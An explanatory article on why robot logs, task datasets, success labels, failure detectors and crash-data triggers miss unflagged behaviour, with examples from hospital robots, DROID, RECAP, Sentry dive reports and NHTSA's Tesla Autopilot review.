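# Behaviour that robot logs miss: why it is hard to audit and how to record it

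## What a deployed robot records and what an audit needs

Deployed robots log what they do. Engineers use these logs to find faults and train new software, operators use them to measure performance, and investigators use them after an accident, much like an aircraft's flight recorder. Most recording, though, is tied to an assigned job or an alert. A robot also spends hours idle, driving back empty or getting out of a corner, and it can do something wrong without triggering an alert. This behaviour may go unrecorded, or be recorded but never reviewed.

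Operating time is all the time a robot is powered and able to move, whether or not it has a task. Unflagged behaviour is anything the robot does during that time that no automatic rule, operator or reviewer marked as deserving attention, whether or not it was recorded. Anyone who wants to know how a robot behaves has to account for all of its operating time, but the logs usually cover only part of it.

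### From sensor to reviewer

In essence, every robot collects sensor data, uses software to make decisions based on those data, and sends commands to its motors. Starting from this description, *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) lists what an "ethical black box" should record. The paper proposes that every robot carry one, modelled on the flight recorder. Its example is Pepper, a social robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors. The recorder would keep sampled and compressed camera images, sound, accelerometer readings and touches on the screen. It would also keep the software's high-level decisions, since sensor data alone don't explain why the robot turned left, for example.

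A robot does not always move as commanded. Winfield and colleagues ask for records of both the demands that the control system sends out and the sampled positions of the joints. A wheel may stay still despite a command because a trolley has wedged it, or a person may push a robot whose motors are slack, moving it without any command. Neither event can be identified from only one of the two records. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) goes further and asks for all the data from a run, if possible without loss, so that engineers can later scrub back and forth through events that happened too fast to follow live.

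The stored record is usually less detailed, and it is spread across several places. In *Autonomous mobile robot operations in production logistics*, Klein and Jeong (2026) published the records of one transport robot over nine eight-hour shifts in a Stockholm laboratory. The records include tables of jobs, the operations that make up each job, dispatch events (an operation started, timed out or finished) and robot states such as position, speed and battery charge. They note that different software components typically produce and store these data, and that people analyse them separately. Only the robot-state table covers the robot between jobs. The software queried the robot once a second but saved a row only when some value had changed. If the shifts lasted exactly eight hours, it made about 259,000 queries and saved 140,386 rows, or 54%. A missing row should mean that nothing changed, but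 a reader cannot confirm this from the gap alone, because a dropped connection or a stalled logger would leave the same gap.

Klein and Jeong also removed about 2% of the rows during cleaning, because the robot's estimate of its own position was invalid or a value was physically implausible. Those rows are noise in a study of how long jobs take, but an auditor might want to see the moments when a robot did not have a valid position. The removed rows are still available in the raw tables, which Klein and Jeong released as well.

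Robots that gather training data often record more narrowly. Task data are records kept because they belong to an assigned task, usually to train the robot or measure its success. They are usually stored as episodes. An episode is the complete record of one task attempt, with a start, an end and usually a label for success or failure. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) describes a system that starts collecting data only once the robot, its sensors, the chamber and the recording equipment meet set readiness conditions. This keeps bad data out of the training set, but it also means that a robot with a broken camera produces no episode.

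Data saved to a robot's disk may not stay there. Spot, a four-legged robot used for industrial inspection, sets aside 60 gigabytes for its data buffer and deletes the oldest files once the buffer exceeds that limit, according to Boston Dynamics' *Data Buffer Overview*. Engineers call this a ring buffer, meaning fixed storage in which new data overwrite the oldest data unless a trigger saves them. A trigger is a rule that saves or sends data when a measured value meets a condition. On Spot, a user can tie a log to an event such as a navigation failure, as Boston Dynamics' *Using the Log Status Service* illustrates. A flag is a mark, set by software or a person, that a moment deserves attention. When a Spot operator types a comment into the log, the robot keeps its internal data from around that time for longer, so the flag affects which data survive as well as which data somebody later looks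 at.

Settings partly determine what a robot then uploads as telematics, the general name for data that a machine sends to its maker or operator over a network. Intrinsic's *Log options*, a guide to one robot-software platform, describes how developers can set cloud synchronisation, local buffering, rate limits and retention separately for each source of events. Under Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, last updated in March 2025, Spot automatically sends performance metrics such as hours of use, distance walked, falls and collisions, without images; some customers can switch this off. Service logs, which hold raw sensor data, leave the robot only if the customer agrees or sends them. Only Boston Dynamics can read these logs, and it deletes them six months after upload unless it still needs them. A customer could therefore learn that its Spot had fallen four times but be unable to read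 the service logs of those falls.

Someone still has to read the logs. Opentrons' laboratory robots write constantly to several log files, even when idle. According to the company's *Flex Log Files*, owners don't need to download or examine these files in normal operation, but support staff may ask for them after a failure.

### Investigation and audit

That practice suits an investigation, which starts from a known event. Winfield and colleagues list three questions for an investigation to answer: what happened, why, and what has to change so that it does not happen again. In their invented example, an elderly woman, Rose, falls in her kitchen, and her assistance robot, which should call for help, does not. The robot's log contains no entry for the fall. The investigators still find the cause, because a neighbour found Rose and they know which day to examine. They interview the paramedics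 and the cleaner, learn that the cleaner wiped the robot down with disinfectant every week, and find in the log that the robot had been losing its connection to the flat's central hub around the time of the fall.

An auditor has no such starting point and must establish what happened over a period, how often, and whether the record is complete enough to tell. For Rose's robot, an auditor would want to know for how many hours of the past year it could not have detected a fall in her flat. The log in the example covers only the previous 24 hours, so it would hardly help the auditor, though it served the investigators well.

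*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which concerns software agents, not robots, suggests that developers store complete activity logs for a default period and extend that period if an investigation becomes necessary. This rule also depends on somebody noticing an event before the period runs out.

Financial auditors have long treated false entries and missing entries as separate problems. The American standard on audit evidence, PCAOB's *AS 1105*, distinguishes the claim that recorded transactions occurred from the claim that the accounts include every transaction they should. An auditor can check the first claim by taking an entry and looking for the event behind it, but has to start from a source outside the entries to check the second. The standard therefore requires auditors who rely on a company's own information to test whether it is complete, or to test the controls meant to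 ensure that it is. A missing sale may still appear in a customer's or a bank's records, but a robot that clips a wheelchair in an empty corridor may leave no independent record of the collision.

Under the same standard, auditors may select items because they look suspicious or unusual, but they may not project what they find there onto the whole population. Clips saved by a trigger are selected in this way, so if ten in a hundred show the robot driving too close to people, that gives no rate for the hours in which no trigger fired. To estimate that rate, an auditor needs a review sample, meaning recorded time chosen at random for inspection, regardless of flags. The sample can't include time that the robot didn't record.

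A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for judging robots in use, notes that a lack of recorded harm may reflect limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or chance. It recommends that evaluators interpret field evidence in light of the amount of exposure and what the monitoring is known to cover. It also recommends that deployers record near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), abnormal contact, repeated retries and corrections by people. Because nobody was hurt, few of these events would prompt an investigation.

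### Four cases

Whether an auditor can learn about something a robot did depends on whether a person or system flagged it and whether there is enough data to reconstruct it. A hospital trial in Badalona, Spain, provides examples of most combinations of these two conditions. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* (Gebellí and Ros, 2025) describes the trial, in which a robot patrolled a ward for elderly patients, looking for people who had fallen or left their beds. It made 641 rounds over 327.8 hours.

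The robot raised 225 navigation alarms when it could not free itself and needed a member of staff to clear the way. The system recorded the time and type of each alarm and who dealt with it. An auditor can use these records to count the failures and see on which days they clustered, but would need more information to find out what had blocked the robot.

The robot raised 14 fall alarms, and the nurses marked every one as false. The system sent an image to the nurses' phones with each alarm but, to protect patients, never stored it, so the nurses' verdicts are the only evidence of whether the alarms were correct. Some of the verdicts in the log are wrong. It lists 28 of the 68 closed-door alarms as true and 40 as false, but confused staff on certain shifts had swapped true and false in early reports. An auditor knows when each alarm occurred but has no image to check the verdict against.

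Some errors are recorded but not flagged. This happened in Klein and Jeong's laboratory, in the job software rather than the robot itself. On the evening of 30 July 2026, one operation timed out, and a programming error then caused the software to stop creating the jobs that carry empty boxes back for refilling. The boxes piled up for the rest of the shift. The researchers had dashboards running throughout each shift, but they discovered the error from the number of recorded jobs, which was 121, compared with at least 148 in every other shift. Because the data still exist in a case like this, an auditor can search the old records with a new question in mind and refine the search if the first one is too crude.

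**Some failures are neither flagged nor recorded.** One participant in Badalona lay down on the floor to test the robot, and it failed to detect them. A missed detection raises no alarm, and the system kept no images, so Gebellí and Ros know of the failure only because the participant mentioned it. Three patients fell during the trial while the robot was idle or patrolling other rooms. A search of the robot's alarms would find none of this, just as it would find nothing after a day without failures, so an auditor cannot tell how many such events there were. Witnesses or building cameras may reveal a few of these events. For the rest, the only remedy is to record differently from then on.

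Auditors can search a ring buffer for unflagged behaviour today, but they can't recover it next week, after newer data have replaced it.

### A hospital delivery robot

A hypothetical robot that carries samples and medicines around a hospital can illustrate the quantities involved. *Scalable and heterogenous mobile robot fleet-based task automation in crowded hospital environments* (Valner, Masnavi and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of a similar robot at Tartu University Hospital in Estonia. In the trial, a medical worker in intensive care loaded blood samples and pressed a button on a touchscreen. The robot drove through two doors and along a narrow, busy hallway to the laboratory, where someone unloaded it and confirmed the delivery. It then drove back and stood idle until the next request.

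The hypothetical robot operates 10 hours a day and spends 4 of them in task episodes, for which it keeps full sensor and motor data. Outside the episodes it keeps such data only when a trigger fires. On a typical day that happens six times, and each time the robot saves a 30-second clip. Six clips come to three minutes, or 0.05 hours. Coverage is the share of operating time for which the records hold a given kind of data:

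coverage = (4 + 0.05) / 10 = 40.5%

The remaining 59.5% of the day, 5 hours and 57 minutes, leaves no detailed record.

The coverage figure applies to only one kind of data. The same robot might log its battery level all day, with 100% coverage, but that would be of little use to someone asking how it behaves around patients. The share of incidents that the records capture may also differ from 40.5%. The six clips add only half a percentage point to coverage, yet with well-chosen triggers they may capture a large share of the day's incidents. They may also miss every incident of a kind that nobody thought to write a rule for.

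In six hours on a ward, several things could happen to a robot that its log might miss or only partly record. The robot could wait for eight minutes in a doorway while porters steer a bed around it. Because its speed stays at zero, a log that stores only changes might add hardly a line. It could brush past a patient too lightly for any contact sensor to respond. It could fall at the threshold of a lift, and a trigger might save the 30 seconds around the fall but none of the minutes it then spends getting upright next to people waiting. Or a nurse in a hurry could release its motors and push it against the wall. Valner and colleagues consider this necessary, since medical staff must be able to stop a robot and move it out of the way. In Badalona, staff had instructions to press the emergency button and return the robot to its dock by hand if it stayed stuck after they had cleared the obstacles.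 They pressed the button 45 times.

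## How task datasets and success labels leave behaviour out

The hypothetical hospital robot keeps full data for its task episodes, but someone has to decide when an episode starts and stops, whether to keep it and whether it was a success. Each of these decisions can remove behaviour from the record or make it hard for an auditor to find.

### Recording an episode

LeRobot is a software package from the company Hugging Face for recording and training robots. Typically, a person steers a robot arm through a task many times, and the software then uses the recordings to train a policy, the program that turns sensor readings into movements. Hugging Face's *Imitation Learning on Real-World Robots* teaches users to record a dataset, train a policy on it, and then evaluate the policy.

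The person recording uses a keyboard to control the session. According to Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, the right arrow saves the episode and moves to the next, the left arrow deletes the current episode and restarts it, and Escape ends the session and uploads the data. Someone who sees the arm knock over a cup has good reason to press the left arrow, because a policy trained on that episode might learn to knock over cups. The deleted attempt never reaches the dataset, and the standard columns don't count deletions, so 50 clean episodes could come from 50 attempts or from 80.

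After each episode, somebody puts the objects back where they started. A guide to the recording software from OpenBot gives defaults of 60 seconds for an episode and 60 seconds for the reset that follows. With these settings, a session of 50 episodes takes about 100 minutes, but the dataset leaves out the 50 minutes of resets, including the times when a person has their hands in the robot's workspace.

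The saved data don't show how long these gaps were. Hugging Face's *LeRobotDataset v3.0* describes the format, which combines camera video with tables of sensor and motor data. *LeRobot Dataset v3*, a set of technical notes on it, lists five fixed columns for each frame: its number in the dataset, its episode, its number within the episode, its task and its time. The software calculates the time by dividing the frame's number within the episode by the frame rate, so the time restarts at zero in every episode. Two neighbouring episodes could have been recorded a minute or a month apart. If the recorder stalled for three seconds mid-episode, the calculated times would still be evenly spaced. Developers can add a column for clock time, but the format doesn't require one.

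A recording may also stop before the task has ended, because time ran out or somebody pressed a key. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that another format, RLDS (Reinforcement Learning Datasets), distinguishes the last recorded step from a state in which the task has ended. The survey recommends that every episode keep a permanent identifier and links to the robot, the operator or policy version, the calibration and the processing history. It also recommends keeping the original signals traceable from the selected and edited versions used for training, so that engineers can correct a wrong label without collecting the data again. An auditor would need the same links to find out what the selection removed.

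Dataset formats can require very little information about how the data was produced. *Minari* (2026) describes a system for sharing reinforcement-learning datasets in which the only mandatory details about a dataset are its identifier, number of episodes and number of steps. The software computes the two numbers. The author's name, the policy that produced the data and a link to the collection code are optional.

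### What DROID stores

*DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) is a useful historical example because it describes in detail how a large dataset was collected. Over 12 months, 50 people used 18 identical robot arms to collect 76,000 successful episodes. A collector wheeled the robot to a new place, positioned and calibrated the cameras, and entered every task that seemed possible there. The software then picked one of these tasks at random, and the collector steered the arm through it and marked whether the attempt succeeded. After at most about 100 episodes, the collector moved on.

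Each episode contains video from three stereo cameras and the position and velocity of the joints, the gripper and the end of the arm, all at 15 readings per second. It also includes the motor commands, the camera calibration, the building, the collector's identifier, the type of scene and up to three instructions describing the task. Crowd workers wrote the instructions afterwards. A worker asked to describe the task will write something like "put the mug in the sink", even if the arm also brushed against a kettle.

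The 76,000 episodes total 350 hours, which is about 17 seconds per episode and roughly 19 hours per robot for the whole year. Between episodes there were resets, idle time and handovers in which people moved the robot to another room or rearranged the scene. The software also occasionally prompted collectors to nudge the robot's base, move a camera or change the lighting before they continued. An auditor studying how the robot behaved while people worked around it would want records of this time between episodes.

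The episodes also show few people. The procedure aimed to keep the person steering the robot out of the camera's view, which makes sense for training because the robot will later have to work without that person. Someone standing behind the robot may not appear in any image. The dataset also omits anything that happens after the collector stops recording. If the robot puts a glass down too close to the edge of a table and the glass falls ten seconds later, the dataset contains only a successful placement.

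Khazatsky and colleagues released about 16,000 unsuccessful episodes alongside the successful ones, but left them out of the dataset's headline size. These failures make up about 17% of all saved attempts. An auditor can watch the videos and look for a cause, but the published list of fields has no entry for why an attempt failed, or for anything that went wrong in an attempt that succeeded.

### Robots that learn from their own work

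More recent systems also learn from what a robot does on its own. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method developed at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The researchers applied it to a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Their robot, which had two arms and three cameras, folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso.

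In RECAP, the robot attempts a task, and people label each episode as a success or a failure. An expert may take over during an episode to correct a mistake. The researchers then train a second network, the value function, to estimate from the camera images how many steps remain until the task succeeds. Using these estimates, they mark each action as better or worse than a threshold and train the robot's model on all the actions and their marks. When the robot is used again, they prompt the model to produce the better kind of action.

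Failed episodes therefore stay in the training data, which is better than deleting them. The method more than doubled the number of successful espressos and difficult laundry items per hour, and it roughly halved the failure rate. But people still decided what counted as a success. For espresso, the robot had to complete every step within 200 seconds without a critical mistake, such as spilling the coffee. Raters judged several aspects of quality, and the researchers combined their judgements into one label per episode.

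One experiment shows how much depends on that definition. The researchers laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led the earlier policy to fold it badly, and they counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of training with 600 episodes each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. RECAP can therefore remove a specific bad habit once someone counts it as a failure, but it offers no comparable help with habits that nobody thought to score.

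Expert corrections are a partial exception, because an expert can react to bad behaviour that the success criteria don't mention. RECAP always marks corrections as good actions, whatever the value function estimates. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts the method to humanoid robots in shops, follows the same rule. But an expert can only correct a problem they see and recognise. Amin and colleagues had experts monitor only some of the episodes, and note that corrections mainly fix large mistakes.

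### A delivered tray and a blocked fire door

Suppose the hospital robot is taking a tray of medicines to a ward when it meets porters with a bed. To let them pass, it stops in the doorway of a fire door, which normally stands open and swings shut when the alarm sounds. For the half minute the robot is there, the door could not close if a fire broke out. The robot then drives on, a nurse takes the tray and confirms the delivery, and the episode ends after 240 seconds with the label "success".

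This label is correct because the tray arrived, which was all anyone asked about the episode. The camera images may well show the door frame on both sides of the robot, so an auditor who watched the whole video could find the problem. But the label gives the auditor no reason to choose this video over one of any other successful delivery.

Training on the episode could make matters worse. RECAP uses this reward at each step *t* of an episode whose last step is *T*:

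- 0 if *t* = *T* and the task succeeded
- −*C* if *t* = *T* and the task failed, where *C* is a large constant
- −1 at every other step

With one step per second, the delivery earns a total reward of −240. Suppose the robot had instead waited three metres before the doorway, leaving the door free, and the trip had taken ten seconds longer. The total would then be −250. The safer trip earns a lower reward because the reward depends only on time and success.

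The same thing happens to the individual actions. RECAP compares them by their advantage, which it calculates by adding the rewards over the next few steps to the value at the end of those steps and then subtracting the value at the start. Say that the value function predicts 120 more steps as the robot approaches the door, and that we look 40 steps ahead. If the robot waits in the doorway, 75 steps remain after that. If it waits further back, 85 remain:

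waiting in the doorway: −40 + (−75) − (−120) = +5

waiting clear of the door: −40 + (−85) − (−120) = −5

With a threshold of zero, training marks the stop in the doorway as good and the safer stop as bad. Amin and colleagues choose a threshold for each task. A lower threshold might mark both stops as good, but no threshold could mark only the safer stop as good.

The value function receives camera images, so it could in principle learn to recognise a blocked door. But it learns to predict how soon a delivery will succeed, so a blocked door would affect its estimate only if blocked doors tended to come before delays or failures. Blocking a fire door that nobody needs that day does not delay the delivery or make it fail.

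The hospital could count any delivery that blocks a fire door as a failure, just as the espresso criteria count spilled coffee. This would probably work for fire doors if the raters checked for blocked ones. It would not catch a robot that frightens a patient or drips disinfectant on the floor until somebody added those failures to the criteria. If the robot delivered the tray, ended the episode and then parked in the doorway, the episode the raters judged would not include the blocked door.

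### Detectors trained on successes and failures

Some robots have a failure detector, a program that runs alongside the policy and raises an alert when a task seems to be going wrong. It checks every step instead of only the outcome, so it might flag the robot in the doorway, depending on how the researchers trained it.

*SAFE* (2025) presents a detector for VLA models. The researchers run a model on several tasks and label each episode as a whole, with *y* = 1 for failure and *y* = 0 for success. Nobody has to mark the moment when something went wrong. At each step, they take a list of numbers from the model's final internal layer, just before it produces a movement. A small neural network turns these numbers into a failure score. In one version, called SAFE-MLP, the network gives each step a value between 0 and 1 and adds up the values since the start, so the score *s* at step *t* lies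 between 0 and *t*. Training minimises this quantity, added up over all the episodes:

*y* · Σ (*t* − *s*) + (1 − *y*) · Σ *s*

Training pushes the score up at every step of a failed episode and down for a successful one. Another version, SAFE-LSTM, uses a network with a memory of earlier steps and gives a score between 0 and 1.

To set a threshold, the researchers then set aside some successful episodes, calculate how the score normally changes over time, and place the threshold a margin above that curve. This technique, conformal prediction, lets them choose a false alarm rate. If they choose 5%, at most about 5% of new successful episodes should ever cross the threshold. The guarantee holds only if the new episodes resemble the ones set aside, which is doubtful for a task that is new to the detector.

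In simulation, the researchers tested three VLA models on ten long household-style tasks and a fourth on eight shorter ones. They kept some tasks out of the detector's training to test whether it could handle new ones. They also tested it on a real Franka Panda arm, using a model that its developers had tuned on DROID, and collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks. The competing methods measured, among other things, how uncertain the model was about its next action, how much its actions varied across several samples, and how close its internal activations were to those from earlier successes and failures.

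The table gives the average simulation results for the methods that the researchers could apply to every model. Each result is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen failed episode scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would give 50.

| Method | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 81.4 | 78.0 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 82.3 | 77.0 |
| Distance to earlier episodes (cosine) | 81.3 | 73.9 |
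| LogpZO, a learned measure of unfamiliarity | 79.7 | 71.0 |
| Variation between sampled actions | 71.3 | 70.8 |

SAFE's advantage is mostly on new tasks, where it beats the best alternative by about four points. On familiar tasks, comparing an episode with earlier ones works almost as well. SAFE-MLP also performed best on the real robot, while SAFE-LSTM came close to the strongest competing method. The detector caught failures including a gripper that closed on nothing, an object that slipped and a robot that froze.

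All of these are failures of the task. The trip with the blocked fire door has the label *y* = 0, so training would push the score down at every step, including the 30 steps in the doorway. If similar trips were among the successes used to set the threshold, their scores would also be treated as normal. If the detector still flagged the robot in the doorway, the researchers' scoring would count that as a false alarm, so a perfect result on this test would require not flagging it.

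### Detectors trained only on successes

A detector trained without examples of failure might avoid this problem, since it flags anything unusual. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built such a detector, FAIL-Detect. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, they argue that manipulation tasks can go wrong in too many ways for anyone to collect examples of them all.

FAIL-Detect works in two stages. First, the researchers train a network on successful demonstrations only to score how unusual a situation is. Their best score, logpZO, comes from a network that learns to turn the observations in these demonstrations into noise with a known bell-shaped distribution. Unfamiliar observations usually end up farther from the centre of this distribution than familiar ones, so the squared distance from the centre serves as the score. Second, they run the policy and apply conformal prediction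 to some of the successful episodes to set a threshold that changes during the task. The system flags a failure at any step where the score exceeds the threshold.

The researchers tested the system on four simulated tasks, such as placing a square on a peg and passing a hammer from one arm to the other. They also had a real two-armed robot fold a towel and clean up a spill. To create unfamiliar conditions, they moved the camera in the simulation, crumpled the towel and put a spatula beside it, or replaced the usual cleaning towel with a green one. They compared the system with two earlier methods, STAC and PCA-kmeans. STAC generates 256 possible action sequences at every step and checks whether they agree with the previous ones. PCA-kmeans measures how far an observation is from clusters of training data.

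Xu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures the detector catches and the share of successes it does not flag. With the best score in each setting, balanced accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. It would probably be somewhat lower if the score had to be chosen in advance. Across 16 comparisons in simulation, logpZO was among the three most accurate methods 11 times, STAC 9 times and PCA-kmeans 3 times. STAC took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 for logpZO, so the researchers left it out of the tests on the real robot.

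FAIL-Detect has a better chance than SAFE of detecting the blocked door. If the robot had never stopped in a fire door during the demonstrations, the view from the doorway might look unfamiliar enough to raise a flag. In support of this, Xu and colleagues found that when the real robot succeeded under unfamiliar conditions, it was often slow or jerky, and the detector's scores were higher than usual. They suggest that some of these episodes should perhaps count as failures. So a detector of this kind can react to a problem in an episode that ended in success.

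There are several reasons not to rely on the score, though. A hospital robot trained on its own successful trips may have stopped in that doorway many times, so the view would be familiar. The threshold is also set from successful episodes, so bad behaviour that is common in them raises the threshold. The score uses only the two most recent observations, so the network cannot distinguish a robot that has just entered the doorway from one that has stood there for five minutes. Xu and colleagues also found that their scores sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images, so a robot standing still with a tray on board would look normal.

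The detector may also flag harmless changes. With a threshold set under normal conditions, most methods flagged nearly every episode, including successful ones, in some of the altered settings on the real robot. Unfamiliar conditions and harmful conduct overlap, but an unfamiliar object such as a green towel can be harmless, and a robot can do something dangerous as part of its normal routine.

Even when a detector responds to the blocked door, its flag may not help much. If 100 of 1,000 deliveries fail, a detector that correctly classifies 75% of the failures and 75% of the successes will flag 75 failed deliveries and 225 successful ones. The trip with the blocked door might be among those 225, but hospital staff who use the flags to find failed deliveries would see that the tray arrived and dismiss the flag as a false alarm.

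### What Sentry's dive reports add

People can write down problems that a success label doesn't capture. Sentry is an underwater robot that the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution uses for deep-sea research, usually on dives of 12 to 24 hours. After each dive, its operators write a report with figures such as dive time and battery use, and a paragraph on what they had planned, what the robot did, why the dive ended and anything else future users might need to know.

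Thierauf and Scheutz, in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, analysed these reports for 445 dives, representing about 5,400 hours of operation. They counted any departure from the plan as a failure event, even if the robot or its operators put it right:

| Outcome | Dives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No problem reported | 253 | 56.9% |
| Departure from the plan, mission completed | 168 | 37.8% |
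| Mission aborted | 24 | 5.4% |

Sentry completed its mission on 421 of 445 dives (94.6%). A dataset with only a success label would show the other 24 as failures. The reports show failure events on 192 dives, and the mission still succeeded on 168 of them.

On dive 510, for example, Sentry was surveying a site called Cathedral Hill with a methane sensor attached to its recovery hook. The sensor caused so much uneven drag that the robot had trouble steering above 0.6 metres per second. Sentry covered all the planned altitudes and came back on time, but its tracks wandered considerably. The operators wrote this down and decided to limit the speed on later surveys. Labelling the dive a "success" would have been fair, but the label would have left out the reason for the new speed limit.

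Thierauf and Scheutz used two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, to read each paragraph of the reports and answer questions about the outcome, the cause and the effect of any failure. The models agreed fully on 264 of 387 categorisations (68%), and the researchers decided the other 123 themselves. In every disagreement about the outcome, GPT-4o had labelled a dive a failure while Claude had labelled it a mission that succeeded despite a problem. The researchers then used Claude to check whether such a dive contained a deviation and counted it as a failure event if it did, so even with a written account, the number of failures depends on how the question is phrased.

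The study is less informative about causes. Thierauf and Scheutz conclude that hardware, software, the environment and people all contribute, and that no single cause accounts for most failures. But the table they cite lists only outcomes, so readers can't check the proportions. They also acknowledge that it is hard to tell from a finished report when a fault began or what it led to, because this generally requires access to the running robot.

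A bigger limitation for an auditor is that the reports contain only what the operators noticed and considered worth mentioning. Some of the 253 dives with no reported problem may have had one that nobody saw. The study defines failure as a departure from the plan, so it would also miss harm that the robot caused while following the plan, such as scraping coral on its route. Hospital staff who wrote similar reports would surely mention a robot that got stuck with a tray of medicines, but they would mention the fire door only if one of them had seen the robot standing there and realised that the door could not close.

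## How triggers, buffers and uploads decide what survives

When the hospital robot stops in a fire door during a delivery, the episode at least contains the images. Outside episodes, the robot keeps detailed data only if a trigger fires. It then has to save the right seconds, upload them and keep them until somebody asks for them. Each step loses a fraction of the events that survived the one before.

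### How a ring buffer works

Suppose the robot keeps the last 60 seconds of camera images and sensor readings in memory, at ten frames per second, so its ring buffer has 600 slots. When a trigger fires, the robot saves the 20 seconds before that moment and the 10 seconds after it, which together make one of the 30-second clips in the earlier example. The software works as follows:

1. Write the newest frame to the next slot. Frame *n* goes into slot *n* mod 600, meaning the remainder after dividing *n* by 600.
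2. Overwrite whatever that slot held. Frame 600 replaces frame 0, frame 601 replaces frame 1, and so on.
3. Test the trigger by comparing the newest readings with each rule, such as "deceleration above 3 metres per second squared".
4. If the readings meet a rule, copy the previous 20 seconds to permanent storage and add the next 10 seconds as they arrive.
5. Put the clip in a queue for upload, usually with a priority, and send it when the robot has a connection.
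6. Delete the clip when its retention period ends or when newer clips need the space.

If the readings never meet a rule, the software only repeats the first three steps, and every frame disappears after a minute.

The seconds before the trigger matter because triggers tend to come late. A contact sensor responds when the robot hits a trolley, but an investigator will want to see the turn that led to the collision. Twenty seconds of earlier recording is probably enough to show that turn, but it may be too little when a robot blocks a fire door. If a rule fires once the robot has stood in the doorway for 30 seconds, the clip begins 10 seconds after the robot stopped and may not show why it stopped.

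Ending the clip at a fixed time has a similar drawback. If the robot hits somebody, stands still for 10 seconds and then drives on with their coat caught in a wheel, a clip that ends 10 seconds after the collision misses the dragging. Designers can have the robot keep recording until it has stood still for a while, or restart the 10 seconds whenever another trigger fires. A collision may also cut the power before the robot has copied the clip, which would erase a buffer held in ordinary memory.

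### Choosing a threshold

UN rules set some of the triggers for recorders in automated vehicles, but the maker of a hospital robot chooses its own. Suppose the maker uses the deceleration rule above, and it is triggered six times a day. The robot would save a clip when it runs into a trolley, but probably not when it brushes past a patient, because a light touch hardly slows it down.

If the maker lowered the threshold to 0.5, the rule might catch some of the light touches, but it would also catch bumps at door sills and ordinary stops. If it fired 600 times a day, the clips would add up to five hours, almost as long as the six hours the robot spends outside its episodes. The storage would fill up much sooner, and a reviewer with 600 flags would have little idea which to check first.

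No threshold for deceleration would catch a robot standing in a fire door, because a stationary robot doesn't decelerate. The maker would need a separate rule, which is easy to write once somebody has thought of the problem. For example, the rule could trigger when the robot has stood in a mapped doorway for more than ten seconds.

### The chance that an event survives

For somebody to be able to examine an event later, the sensors must register it, a trigger must fire, the saved window must include it, the robot must upload the clip, and the clip must still exist when somebody looks for it. The overall chance is the product of five conditional chances, where the vertical bar means "given that":

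P(can be examined) = P(sensed) × P(triggered | sensed) × P(in window | triggered) × P(uploaded | in window) × P(retained | uploaded)

The table applies this to 1,000 occasions on which hospital robots brush past patients outside an episode. All the values are hypothetical.

| Step | Chance, given the previous steps | Events left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors register the event | 0.95 | 950 |
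| A trigger fires | 0.20 | 190 |
| The saved window includes the event | 0.80 | 152 |
| The robot uploads the clip | 0.90 | 137 |
| The clip still exists when somebody looks | 0.90 | 123 |

The result is 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 12%. Most of the loss comes from the trigger, which fails to fire for 760 of the 1,000 events. Making uploads and retention perfect would raise the result only to 15%, while doubling how often the trigger fires for these events would raise it to 25%.

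With continuous recording, the robot wouldn't need a trigger or a window, so both terms would become 1. The result would be 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 77%. This assumes the robot can upload and keep the extra data just as reliably, which may not be true. But continuous recording would still do better unless the combined chance of upload and retention fell from 81% to below 13%.

Actual values would be hard to obtain. A robot's maker can count failed uploads and early deletions in its own systems, but it can't learn from the saved clips how often the trigger fails, because a clip is saved only when the trigger fires. To measure that rate, it would have to stage events, or record continuously for a while and check what the trigger missed.

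The chances also differ between kinds of event. A hard collision is much more likely than a light touch to fire a trigger, but also more likely to break the antenna the robot needs for the upload. A maker that measured upload reliability on ordinary clips would therefore overestimate it for the worst accidents.

### Which crashes Tesla heard about

Tesla's cars are a historical example of both problems. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed while the driver supervises. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes its review of 956 crashes, from January 2018 to August 2023, in which somebody had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use.

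For the 446 earlier crashes, they had in-depth material such as camera video, data logs and the cars' event data recorders. For the 510 later ones, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some of the crashes. They set aside 131 of the 956 as indeterminate. The detailed analysis included 143 crashes in which the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. For 109 of these, the data were good enough to measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. In 59 of the 109, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds.

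NHTSA also found that Tesla did not know about some crashes involving Autopilot, including severe ones. Tesla largely received crash data only when the car had set off a pyrotechnic device, such as an airbag or a seat-belt tensioner. The car also needed a suitable mobile connection and an undamaged antenna to send the data. In the terms of the calculation above, the trigger was strict and the upload could fail in the worst crashes. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot engaged that had not been reported to Tesla through telematics, but it did not publish a count.

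To show how many crashes such a trigger might miss, NHTSA noted that airbags deployed in only 18% of police-reported crashes in 2021. The figure comes from national data and leaves out crashes that set off only a seat-belt tensioner, so it isn't Tesla's capture rate. Lost connections would reduce the share of crashes whose data reached Tesla. Tesla's safety report cites an NHTSA estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage, and 32% of those with injuries, are never reported to the police, so the 18% figure leaves those out too.

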